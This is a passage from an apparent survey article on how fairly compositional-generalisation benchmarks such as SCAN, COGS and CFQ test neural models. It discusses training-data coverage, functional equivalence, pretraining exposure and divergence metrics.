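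Wei's view that the learned system fails exactly where training lacks an operation is less convincing for questions about objects, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?" Wei says the SLOG training set contains no questions, but Moisio and colleagues describe it as including questions like "What did Emma eat?"

The built-in structure doesn't have to be a tree. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) describes a system that predicts which output symbols each word contributes and then puts them in order. Its results on COGS suggest that weaker structural assumptions are enough to provide some of the benefit.

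### A Transformer program written by hand

An ordinary Transformer has no such rules. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) tests whether it can still represent the solution. Bruns wrote the solution by hand in RASP, a programming language that contains only operations a Transformer can carry out, and used a version of ReCOGS that keeps the position-based labels of COGS.

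The program scored 92.2% on subject modifiers and 100% on every other test. Transformers trained on the same data averaged 19.7% on subject modifiers over 20 runs, and adding one or two layers didn't help.

The program has no rule for building phrases inside phrases. It compares each sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase. When it looks for the noun that fills a role like agent or theme, it ignores any noun that comes straight after a preposition. In "The cake on the table burned", it skips "table" and finds "cake".

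Bruns predicted that a network without this last rule would pick the noun nearest the verb, and trained Transformers did so. Bruns examined 767 cases in which the sentence had a single verb, the agent came before it, and the network made exactly one mistake. In 740 of them, the network labelled the nearest noun as the agent, as if "The cat on the mat ran" meant that the mat ran.

Bruns concludes that the problem is "learning not capability". The program supports the claim that capability isn't the problem, at least for sentences of limited length. It doesn't show that the training data were enough. Bruns first added the preposition rule to fit training sentences, but a rule that makes an exception for subjects would fit them equally well. Bruns chose the general rule, as Kim and Linzen did when they wrote the correct answers.

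Another experiment suggests that the trained networks needed quite specific evidence. Bruns added sentences with modified indirect objects, like "Emma gave the cat on the mat a cookie", to the training data. The average score on subject modifiers was then 22%, not significantly different from 19.7%.

### Given or learned?

In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) objects to treating success with built-in rules as learning. If built-in rules were allowed, a compiler, which applies rules mechanically, would pass, and the training set would be pointless. A score on the benchmark can't show whether a system learned the rules or its designer built them in.

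This is right, so the AM parser and Bruns's program prove only that the subject-modifier task is possible for a system with certain assumptions, not that it is fair. But assumptions vary in how much a system must still learn from the data. In the logic example, the two local functions have eight table entries in total. The baseline learner needs all eight from training. A learner that assumes one-to-one operators needs six, since it can work out the second entry for each operator from the first. A compiler needs none. The second learner still takes three quarters of its solution from the training data, so it would be odd to treat it like the compiler.

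Wei also argues that ordinary Transformers can't fully learn structural generalisation, however good their training data. The argument is about judging the truth of sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that", nested to any depth. It relies on a standard but unproved assumption about which problems need more than a fixed number of parallel steps. The argument has little bearing on subject modifiers in COGS, because they need hardly any nesting and the model has to produce a logical form instead of a truth value.

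### What would settle the dispute

In experiments, ordinary Transformers become almost perfect on "jump" when training includes enough other verbs, even though "twice" still never receives JUMP. Full coverage is therefore unnecessary for some ordinary networks, as well as for parsers with special rules. Whether a failure without coverage should count against a model is still open, and depends on which assumptions we can reasonably expect the model to make.

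One useful experiment would be to train the same system on two artificial languages, leaving the same construction out of both training sets but giving different evidence about its meaning. In the first language, a prepositional phrase would always describe the noun before it, so "The cake on the table burned" would mean what it means in English. In the second, a phrase before the verb would give the location of the event, so the same sentence would mean that the cake burned on the table. Neither training set would include a prepositional phrase before the verb, but other kinds of phrase in that position would show which pattern the language follows. A system that learns from this evidence should interpret the sentence differently in the two languages, whereas one with the English interpretation built in would use it in both.

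It also matters whether designers chose their assumptions with the test in mind. The AM parser mostly avoids this problem, because its basic design came from work on ordinary English text, and Weißenhorn and colleagues copied most of its settings from that work so as not to tailor it to COGS. The distance information, however, was chosen with COGS in mind, so the 49% without it is better evidence about fairness than the 78% with it.

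Suppose several learners not designed for the benchmark gave the intended answers on an uncovered test, and changed those answers when the evidence changed. It would then be reasonable to fault another model trained on the same data for failing that test. If the learners generalised in different ways, a low score would show only that the model's assumptions differ from the designer's.

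## When a held-out combination is not really new

A test can also be too easy. If the training data contain the answer to a held-out combination in another form, a model can pass without generalising compositionally. A pretrained model may already have seen the combination itself during pretraining.

### Different chains, same function

The chains of string operations that Pruthi and colleagues used illustrate the first problem. They combine six operations. Three are "sort", "filter" (keep only the vowels) and "mode" (find the most frequent letter). The others are moving every letter one place along the alphabet, joining two strings, and taking the union of two strings, which lists each letter once.

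Two chains *F* and *F*′ are composition equivalent over a set of inputs *S* if

*F*(*x*) = *F*′(*x*) for every *x* in *S*

"Sort, mode" and "mode, sort" give the same output for every string, because sorting doesn't change how often each letter occurs and a single letter is already in order. "Filter, mode" and "mode, filter" give the same output for some strings, such as "banana", but not for others, such as "tattoo".

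Since many chains agree on only some inputs, Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of chains on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two chains if the outputs matched at least 1% of the time, and put all chains connected by such links into one class. The degree of shared equivalence between training and test is then

δ = (test chains with a classmate in training) / (all test chains)

A 1% threshold is low enough to link operations that usually give different results. Joining two strings and taking their union give the same result when the strings have no letters in common, which happens about 17% of the time for two random strings of six different letters. A 1% threshold would therefore link these two operations, while a 25% threshold would not. Two chains in the same class may also never agree with each other, because they can be linked through other chains. The 720 possible orders of the six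 operations fall into only 14 classes.

### Removing the equivalents

Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on 100,000 examples. They trained some networks only on final answers and others on intermediate labels as well. The table shows how the first group did on new chains of all six operations.

| Test chains with a classmate in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
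| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Having a classmate in training is clearly not enough for the networks to solve a chain. If they had solved 78% of the chains with a classmate and none of the others, they would have scored about 39% in the third row. They did worse on some shared classes, especially small ones, than on others.

The classes also differ in how their chains end, not only in the functions they compute. In one class, the chains usually end with a join or union followed by a letter shift, while in another they end with a union followed by a join. Keeping whole classes out of training may therefore also keep out particular endings. This is a problem of module coverage, and it could cause some of the failures in the first row.

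A second check changes how similar two chains must be to count as equivalent.

| Chains count as equivalent if they agree on at least | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The first row appears to describe the same setting as the earlier table but gives somewhat different scores, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. When no classes are shared at the 75% threshold, no training chain agrees with a test chain on 75% or more of the inputs. A learner that answered each test chain by copying a single training chain would therefore score below 75%, and the networks scored 68%. At every threshold from 25% upwards, the networks score below the threshold, and their scores rise with it, as we would expect if they mostly copied the closest training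 chain.

The clearest evidence comes from a second dataset, in which the six operations are random one-to-one substitutions of letters. No two chains compute the same function, and Pruthi and colleagues split the chains at random, so no particular ending is missing from training. Networks trained only on final answers scored 0% on new chains of every length from two to six, while networks that also received intermediate labels were almost perfect. When the researchers added an operation that does nothing, so that many chains computed exactly the same function, the networks trained only on final answers became almost perfect too.

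By Geiger and colleagues' standard, the zeros don't count against the networks, because they received no intermediate labels. But for chains of two substitutions, the final answers almost always determine the missing ones. Suppose "A, D" is held out, and training contains "A, C", "B, C" and "B, D". To find what "A, D" does to a letter:

1. Apply "A, C" to it.
2. Undo "B, C", by finding the letter that "B, C" turns into the result.
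3. Apply "B, D" to that letter.

Undoing "B, C" cancels the C and leaves a B, which the last step undoes before applying D. This is the same calculation as for the badge prices, with undoing in place of subtraction. A learner that assumed the answers came from two one-to-one steps could pass the test, so the zeros are some evidence about the networks' inductive bias.

### Programs that solve the same problem

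Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. In the part they used, a model must predict a program's output from its code and an input. The benchmark includes several people's solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function even when the code looks very different.

The researchers chose nine problems, each with six programs that solve it, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on three training sets of equal size. The first set contained no programs for these problems, the second contained four of the six programs for five of the problems, and the third contained four of the six for all nine. Accuracy rose substantially on problems for which the training set included other solutions, but hardly improved on those for which it included none. Replacing the functions' names with random strings made little difference, so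 the model wasn't simply recognising names.

This result shows that a new program is a weak test of whether a model can follow code if the model has trained on the same problem. The result is weaker evidence about composition, because the programs also differ in length, structure and libraries, so Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. Performance also improved on a few problems without leaked solutions, possibly because training included similar functions under other names.

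### Does recognising an equivalence deserve credit?

Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. Most benchmarks check only whether the same sequence of symbols occurred in training, so they can count a combination as new even if a training combination computes the same function. The functional definition excludes these cases, but it can also exclude cases of real generalisation.

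A learner who has practised "mode, sort" and then solves "sort, mode" may have reasoned that sorting does not change the letter counts. That takes knowledge of both operations, and nothing in the training data marks the two chains as equivalent, so it would be odd to give the learner no credit.

The networks probably didn't reason this way. Six substitutions and one empty operation, which does nothing, can be arranged in 5,040 orders, which form 720 classes of seven. A learner that had worked out what the empty operation does would need to see at most one order from each class. The networks had to see four or five of the seven before they handled the rest. Those that relied on absolute positions mostly failed when the empty operation came first, where they had not seen it in training.

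A designer can distinguish a learner that copies a familiar chain from one that understands the operations by testing on inputs where nearly equivalent chains give different answers. Copying "filter, mode" gives the right answer to "mode, filter" for "banana" but the wrong one for "tattoo". A learner that understands the operations gets both right, so inputs where the chains agree and inputs where they differ need separate scores.

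Checking intermediate steps can also reveal shortcuts. On the first dataset, networks trained with intermediate labels sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones. On the substitutions, which have no such shortcuts, the final-answer score exactly matched the score for complete solutions.

The functional definition also fits some benchmarks badly. In SCAN, "walk twice" and "walk and walk" both produce WALK WALK. If only the output mattered, "walk twice" would not be new to a learner that had seen "walk and walk", even though the learner still has to know what "twice" means. Pruthi and colleagues developed their definition for chains that process many different inputs, but a SCAN command has only one output.

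It seems better to report functional novelty alongside the usual kind rather than in place of it. A high score on combinations with equivalents in training could come from understanding or from copying, while a high score on combinations without equivalents rules out the simplest kind of copying.

### When the model already knows the word

COGS shows the word "hedgehog" in training only once, as part of a subject, and then tests it as an object. For a network trained from scratch, this is a new combination. But T5 learned from about a trillion tokens of web text, in which "hedgehog" almost certainly appears as an object.

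In 2022, Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky compared this to a 1958 experiment in which Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them were called. Children who said "wugs" must have applied a rule, whereas they could have remembered the plural of a real word like "slug".

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky therefore replaced the controlled words in COGS, in the sentences and in the logical forms. In one version they used made-up strings like "bahufowu", after checking that they didn't occur in C4, the web text T5 was trained on. In another they added new symbols to T5's vocabulary, each with a new vector. They also wrote a control test with the same words in familiar positions, such as "hedgehog" as the subject of other sentences.

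| Form of the controlled words | New positions | Familiar positions |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Made-up strings (four kinds) | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% |
| New symbols, random vectors | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New symbols, average of existing vectors | 7.0% | 37.9% |

These figures cover only the lexical tests. On all of COGS, T5's score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with made-up strings, and to 32% or 6% with new symbols. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points when measured with made-up strings and by about 51 when measured with new symbols. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and also found that replacing words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch.

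The results with made-up strings show that T5 benefited from knowing the English words, but not that it needed to have seen those words in the held-out positions. T5 did at least as well in new positions as in familiar ones, so its difficulty seems to be with handling unfamiliar strings in any position.

New symbols create a gap between the two kinds of position, but they probably overcorrect for earlier exposure. A small version of T5 scored 75% with new symbols when trained from scratch and 28% when fully pretrained. If the symbols had only removed the benefit of earlier exposure, pretraining should have made little difference. Instead it lowered the score, perhaps because the pretrained network couldn't fit such unfamiliar vectors into what it had already learned.

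*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) provides evidence that the benefit of pretraining doesn't come only from exposure to the test words. Models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, still did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, though they can hardly have learned from English sentences containing words such as "hedgehog". Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse, so the benefit depends on what the model learns from.

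### Does knowing the syntax spoil the test?

Jabbar and colleagues defend using pretrained models that have read such sentences but never learned to turn them into logical forms. On this view, T5's good score on subject modifiers in ReCOGS is legitimate, and pretraining helps separate problems of syntax from problems of meaning.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky anticipate this defence and reply that it changes the question. They want to know whether someone who understands "John saw Mary" can thereby understand "Mary saw John" without any evidence about the second sentence, including evidence that people use such sentences. A pretrained model that passes COGS has shown that it can adapt to a new task, which is a different ability.

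Both positions seem reasonable for the claims they are meant to support. Earlier exposure to English matters little when testing whether a model can apply a new kind of output to unfamiliar examples. But it does matter if the claim is that the model can use a word in a context where it has never seen that word, and the word then has to be replaced.

Replacing words with invented ones can't help with the subject-modifier task, though, because "The bahufowu on the table burned" still has a structure that appears in pretraining data. Removing that exposure would require pretraining on text without modified subjects. Word replacement is also harder to apply to newer models, because COGS has been public since 2020 and their training data could include its logical forms as well.

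### Searching the training data

For models with public training data, researchers can look up how often a combination occurred. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes the limits of one common tool, Infini-gram, which counts exact sequences of text. It misses variants that differ by a comma or line break, so the count is only a minimum. A count of zero can also come from a failed query, so researchers need to check that the search can find text known to be present. The index for OLMo 2, a family of open language models, also leaves out the text from the last stage of pretraining.

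Some studies address parts of this problem. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) combines the different names for a country, such as "U.S.A." and "United States", before counting which countries occur together. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counts pairs of years and verb tenses in both OLMo 2's main training data and its last-stage data. But counts like these still miss equivalent sentences or programs that are worded differently.

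Large training sets easily cover the individual words in a test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), 60 billion tokens of web text contained 99.99% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Large training sets also contain many odd-sounding word pairs. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) examined sentences from a contest for deliberately bad opening lines and found that only 10% of their adjective-noun pairs occurred fewer than 100 times in a large web corpus. A test designer therefore can't assume that a combination is new just because it sounds strange.

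Some pairs really are rare. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) used 798 adjective-noun pairs, 180 of which never occur in C4. The task was to answer questions like "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" on a five-point scale. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, matched the distribution of human answers as closely on the 180 missing pairs as on the whole set, with a divergence of 0.17 on both (0 is a perfect match).

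A model could answer by analogy instead of combining meanings. If a counterfeit watch is still a watch, and a scarf is a similar accessory, then a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. Ross and colleagues built a program that used only such analogies. Its divergence on the missing pairs was 0.25 at best, and its errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's. Analogy also misled people in some cases. Most homemade things, such as cookies, are real, but homemade money isn't. These results suggest that Llama did more than copy the nearest familiar pair, though the program had only 279 pairs to draw on and Llama had far more.

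### Two findings about image models

Searches of the training data for CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, seem to give conflicting results. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for test examples whose objects each occur in training but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the examples in which the model had to find a picture from a caption, depending on the training set. CLIP did about as well on them as on familiar combinations, and its success depended on how often each individual object occurred in training.

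Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that pairs matter as well. They measured how much more often two words occur together in captions than chance would predict:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

If two words each occur in one caption in 1,000, they would occur together by chance in one caption in a million. If they actually occur together in one in 100,000, the ratio of actual to chance frequency is 10. Dividing by the chance frequency keeps a pair from scoring low merely because its words are rare.

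Qu and Xie generated pictures of 200,000 pairs and tested whether CLIP could identify one object in each. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Larger models reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The program that generated the pictures may have drawn unusual pairs poorly, but the researchers also found a 10-point gap when they pasted small images of objects into real photographs.

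The two studies define novelty differently. Wiedemer and colleagues count a picture of a dog, a bicycle and an umbrella as new if the three never occur together in training, even if every pair is common. Many of their new examples could therefore contain only pairs that appeared in training. They also compare combinations seen at least once with combinations never seen, whereas Qu and Xie compare very common pairs with very uncommon ones. CLIP can probably handle many unseen combinations but still does better on pairs that are common in its training data. Researchers testing image models should therefore report how common the pairs are, as well as whether the whole combination is new.

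### When nobody can search the data

When a model's training data are secret, researchers often search a public corpus instead. Qu and Xie found some support for this practice when they tested a system built on one such model, OpenAI's version of CLIP. The system's accuracy varied with how often each pair appeared in a public dataset, and the relationship was almost exactly the same for a system trained on that dataset.

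This shows that general frequencies carry over from one corpus to another, but a count of zero is less reliable. A pair we expect to see three times in a corpus has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, of never occurring in it. We would expect to see the same pair 30 times in a training set ten times larger. Some of the 180 pairs missing from C4 may therefore have appeared in Llama 3's training data, which are secret.

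In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) took more care to check that combinations were absent from training data. Their questions require two facts, such as the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth and the host country of that year's Olympics. A model trained on text where "Scarlett Johansson" often appears near "United States" could guess the answer without using either fact. They found that such shortcuts were possible for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset. For their own dataset, they kept only questions where the first entity named and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion public documents, and then checked the results with Google searches.

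When the best models of the time knew both facts, they still answered over 80% of the questions correctly if the missing link was a country, but only about 6% if it was a year. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions that remained after the filter have a country as the link, so the first figure is based on few questions. A strict search can therefore remove most of the cases a researcher would like to test.

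Other substitutes for searching the training data are weaker. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) uses Google Books counts to show that its noun phrases are unusual, but discards phrases with a count of zero, which are the most likely to be new. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) compares pretrained models' scores on a random split with their scores on held-out combinations. A large gap suggests that earlier exposure hasn't made the held-out items easy, but a small gap could come from either exposure or generalisation.

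Test designers can also invent the material, as Berko did. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on tasks in made-up languages and searches eight public corpora and the web for key phrases from them. For the two tasks it details, short sequences of words in the corpora didn't predict the right answers. Invented words make it much less likely that a model has seen the test sentences, but the languages may still follow patterns the model learned from real ones.

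## Measuring how far a test set departs from its training set

In most benchmarks, the training set contains some of the combinations needed for the test and lacks others, and some combinations appear far more often than others. Researchers have proposed several ways to score this partial coverage, but a score may not be enough to decide whether a test is fair.

### Atom and compound divergence

The best-known measures come from *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, by Daniel Keysers and others at Google. They apply to data generated from rules, where each rule is an atom and each combination of rules within an example is a compound. Keysers and colleagues want the test set to have nearly the same mix of atoms as the training set but a very different mix of compounds. A low score then reflects the new combinations rather than unfamiliar parts.

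In their example, training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test contains "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Each verb, name and question form appears equally often in both sets, but in the test each verb appears with the other question form.

Let *p*ₖ be the share of atom or compound *k* in training, and *q*ₖ its share in the test. The divergence is

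*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ^α *q*ₖ^(1−α)

where α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose we count only pairs of question form and verb. In the example, the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. Now change a tenth of the training questions so that each of the two test pairs makes up 5% of training and each of the old pairs 45%. The atoms are still evenly balanced, but the compound divergence falls to

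1 − 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.21

With α at 0.5, it would have fallen only to 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent because they think whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. Their full calculation also includes larger compounds and gives less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one.

### Accuracy on CFQ

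The researchers used these measures to build CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many about films, that a model must turn into database queries. An algorithm adds questions to the training or test set one at a time, choosing each to keep the two divergences close to their targets. In the hardest splits, the compound divergence is about 0.7 and the atom divergence is 0.02. The researchers also split SCAN this way.

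| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, hardest splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, hardest splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while length accounted for only 11% to 22%. More data helped little once the training set reached about 80,000 questions.

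The measure is less reliable for a single split. The three hardest CFQ splits have almost the same compound divergence, between 0.69 and 0.71. But the networks scored 29% to 37% on the first and, given the averages in the table, must have scored only about 10% on the other two.

Keysers and colleagues also looked at the test questions that every network got wrong in every run, about 5,000 of the 12,000 in the first split. One was whether a male film director edited and directed two films. The training set has 1,432 questions that join two verbs in this way and 909 that join two objects, but none that do both. The incorrect query they analyse omits the condition that the director edited the second film.

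They believe a compositional learner should get this right from the training data. Training again shows three of four combinations, so their belief is reasonable if joining verbs and joining objects work independently. We can't tell from the divergence whether they do.

The "jump" test doesn't meet their conditions. Its atom divergence is 0.08, four times the limit they set for their own splits, because "jump" is in every test command but hardly any training commands. A low score could therefore come from the word's rarity as well as from the new combinations.

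### Local structures that training never showed

Compound divergence gives one score for a whole test set, but some items are much harder than others. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, tried to predict which items are hard. They fine-tuned four pretrained models, two sizes each of T5 and BART, to turn sentences into small programs. On 75% to 87% of test items, depending on the dataset, all four models were right or all four were wrong. Had their errors fallen at random, they would have agreed in this way on only 16% to 57%. The difficulty of an item therefore depended mostly on the item and the training data, at least for these fairly similar models.

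Bogin and colleagues draw each program as a tree. A local structure is a small connected piece of the tree, such as a symbol and the one directly below it, or two neighbours below the same symbol. They class an item as hard if its program contains a local structure that never occurs in training, unless training contains a similar one.

For example, the program for "either there are more dogs than white animals or there is a dog" has the symbol `exists` directly below `or`. When the training set lacked this pair, all four models wrote the program correctly up to that point and then wrote something else instead of `exists`.

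Training might still contain `most` below `or`. Whether this helps depends on how alike `exists` and `most` are, which the rule judges by the symbols that occur around them. Suppose that the two occur below exactly the same symbols in training, which counts as 100%, but that only one of the two symbols found below either of them occurs below both, which counts as 50%. Their similarity is then the average, 75%. Two structures that differ in just this symbol have the same similarity, and structures that differ in more than one symbol have none. The predicted easiness of a program *P* is

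*e*(*P*) = min over *s* in *P* of max over *t* in training of sim(*s*, *t*)

where *s* and *t* are local structures. A program is therefore only as easy as its least familiar piece.

Given one item that most of the models got right and one that most got wrong, the rule rated the first as easier 78% to 93% of the time, with the best size of local structure for each dataset. Predictions based on length did no better than chance. The rule was least accurate on questions that people had phrased in their own words, probably because it uses only the program, not the wording.

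Bogin and colleagues then averaged their predictions over each test set to compare the rule with a version of compound divergence. The table gives the correlation between predicted easiness and the models' average accuracy. COVR consists of artificial questions and statements about animals, while Overnight contains questions on several everyday subjects.

| Measure | COVR (124 splits) | Overnight (50 splits) |
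|---|---|---|
| Local structures of 2 symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Local structures of up to 3 symbols | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Local structures of up to 4 symbols | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Compound divergence | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The rule did better at every size. The comparison is slightly unfair to compound divergence, because its inventors designed it to construct splits, not to predict the difficulty of splits made in other ways.

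The researchers also used the rule to build new tests. When they held out a pair of symbols together with every similar pair, average accuracy on COVR was 19.7%, compared with 94.6% when they held out program patterns at random. When they left about half of the similar pairs in training, accuracy was 92.6%. This is direct evidence for the exception in the rule. The exception resembles Jabbar and colleagues' idea that a learner can treat a new word like others of its class.

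The rule can overestimate difficulty, however, because it uses only the most similar structure and not the number of similar ones. In SCAN, "jump" and "walk" share only one training context, the verb on its own, so their similarity is low and the rule rates "jump twice" as hard. Adding a hundred more verbs like "walk" does not change this rating, but networks trained with enough extra verbs become almost perfect on "jump".

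### Shifts in position and in pairs

Pruthi and colleagues measure coverage in their chains of operations with two numbers. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution matches another:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here *q* is the distribution in the test and *p* the distribution in training. For chains of *k* operations, the position-wise shift averages this over the positions, and the pairwise shift applies it to neighbouring pairs:

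*D*_pos = (1/*k*) Σⱼ KL(*q*ⱼ ‖ *p*ⱼ)

*D*_pair = KL(*q*_pair ‖ *p*_pair)

where *q*ⱼ and *p*ⱼ show how often each operation comes in position *j*.

Suppose three of the six operations fill the first position in 90% of training chains, and the other three do so in 90% of test chains. The shift at that position is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If an operation appears in a position in the test set but never in that position in training, the shift is infinite.

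Pruthi and colleagues varied the shift by making some operations more likely at each position in training and the others more likely there in the test. On the chains of string operations, accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise shift grew, both for networks trained only on final answers and for networks that also received intermediate labels. Larger pairwise shifts also lowered accuracy for both. But on the letter substitutions, pairwise shifts did little harm until some pairs were missing from training.

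Biased sampling also reduces the number of distinct chains. At the strongest setting, a sample of 360 chains contained only 50 distinct ones. The researchers therefore trained other networks on equally few distinct chains without any shift. On the string operations, the smaller number of distinct chains explained only part of the fall in accuracy.

Changing the length of the chains has a similar effect. The researchers filled the gaps in shorter chains with an operation that does nothing, so chains of different lengths have different operations in each position. Networks with intermediate labels were almost perfect on new chains of the length they had trained on, but did well on other lengths only if they were close to the training length.

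Most of these shifts would make no difference to Geiger and colleagues' baseline learner, which needs each row only once. Networks, however, clearly depend on how often something appears in training. A training set can therefore be fair by Geiger and colleagues' 2019 definition and still make a test much harder by showing some of the necessary evidence only rarely.

### When divergence and accuracy rise together

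In Moisio and colleagues' 120 versions of SCAN, networks were more accurate when compound divergence was higher, with correlations of 0.94 for new verbs, 0.96 for new direction patterns and 0.89 for new ways of reordering phrases. Accuracy also rose with atom divergence, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.97. On CFQ, by contrast, accuracy was lower when compound divergence was higher.

Both results can be right because divergence can rise for two different reasons. On CFQ, all the questions come from one fixed collection, and divergence rises when the combinations in the test disappear from training. In the SCAN versions, the test never changes, and divergence rises when training gains verbs and patterns that the test doesn't use.

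The formula shows why added variety has this effect. Suppose that a training set keeps its old mix of compounds in a share *s* of its data and fills the rest with compounds that never occur in the test. Every *p*ₖ in the sum shrinks to *s* × *p*ₖ, so if we ignore the weighting of larger compounds, the new divergence is

*D*′ = 1 − *s*^0.1 (1 − *D*)

If *D* was 0.40 and half of the training data is new, *D* rises to 0.44, even though the test is the same, every old combination is still in training, and the new data gives the network more evidence about which words behave alike. The Kullback–Leibler measures have the same weakness. Halving the share of every relevant operation in the training data adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the shift.

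The experiments also differ in how much the mix of atoms changes between training and test. On CFQ, the researchers kept atom divergence at or below 0.02, whereas in the SCAN versions it rose together with compound divergence. The SCAN results therefore don't contradict the finding that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises, even when the mix of atoms stays nearly the same.

They do count against the broader claim by Keysers and colleagues that compound divergence seems to capture the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. Moisio and colleagues conclude that it is too vague to be a general measure, because a high value can reflect either a more demanding test or more support from the training data. This seems right when comparing training sets with different vocabularies or grammars, but the measure is still useful for comparing different splits of one dataset.

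A simple remedy would be to report separately the share of test compounds that never occur in training. That share rises when designers remove combinations from training, but stays the same when they only add variety.

### Do different benchmarks agree?

If benchmarks measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes checked this with six models and 18 ways of splitting four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. GeoQuery and Spider contain database questions written by people. The models were T5, BART, a Transformer and two recurrent networks trained from scratch, and a system designed for compositional tasks.

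They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two rankings without ties, τ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. Six models form 15 pairs, so if two tests rank nine pairs in the same order and six in opposite orders, τ is 0.2.

Agreement averaged 0.22 over all pairs of tests. Repeated runs on the same test agreed with one another at 0.76, so noise from the training runs does not fully explain the low average. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7.

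The choice of test can greatly change how two models compare. T5 and BART scored similarly on the new combinations in COGS, at 82.9% and 78.6%, but on the "jump" test in SCAN, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%.

How well two tests agreed depended slightly more on the source of their data than on the kind of combination they held out. Agreement averaged 0.38 between different splits of the same dataset and 0.32 between the same kind of split on different datasets. When Sun and colleagues held out longer examples in all four datasets, the average was only 0.16. Tests made from questions that people had written agreed much better with one another, at 0.54.

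Several of the closest matches were between an ordinary random split and a compositional one. For instance, agreement was 0.84 between GeoQuery's random split and a Spider split with held-out query patterns. A compositional test can thus rank models much like an ordinary test of how well they learned a task.

The comparison covers only six models, all small by current standards, so newer models might produce more consistent rankings. But the disagreement between rankings makes it risky to treat a model's score on one benchmark as a measure of its general ability to combine parts. It also means that two datasets with the same divergence, such as 0.7, may require different abilities.

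### What a number can certify

Extreme values do show something about coverage. If the position-wise shift is finite, training contains every operation in each position where the test uses it. If the pairwise shift is finite, training contains every neighbouring pair in the test. If the compound divergence is 1, training contains none of the test compounds included in the calculation.

Values in between mostly predict how hard a test will be for networks like those researchers have already tried. A hard test can still be fair. If a designer excused every failure on items that Bogin and colleagues' rule classifies as hard, only failures on the other items would count, and the results would no longer show the models' main weakness.

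No such number can certify that the training data determine the right answers. The badge prices for three shapes and three colours give a clear example. Compare two training sets of five badges each:

- **Linked:** red circle, blue circle, blue square, green square, green triangle
- **Unlinked:** red circle, blue circle, red square, blue square, green triangle

The test in each case is the other four badges. Only the linked set determines their prices, but both sets have a compound divergence of 1, because training and test share no badge. Both also have an atom divergence of 0.05, because two shapes and two colours occur twice in training and once in the test, while the remaining shape and colour occur once in training and twice in the test.

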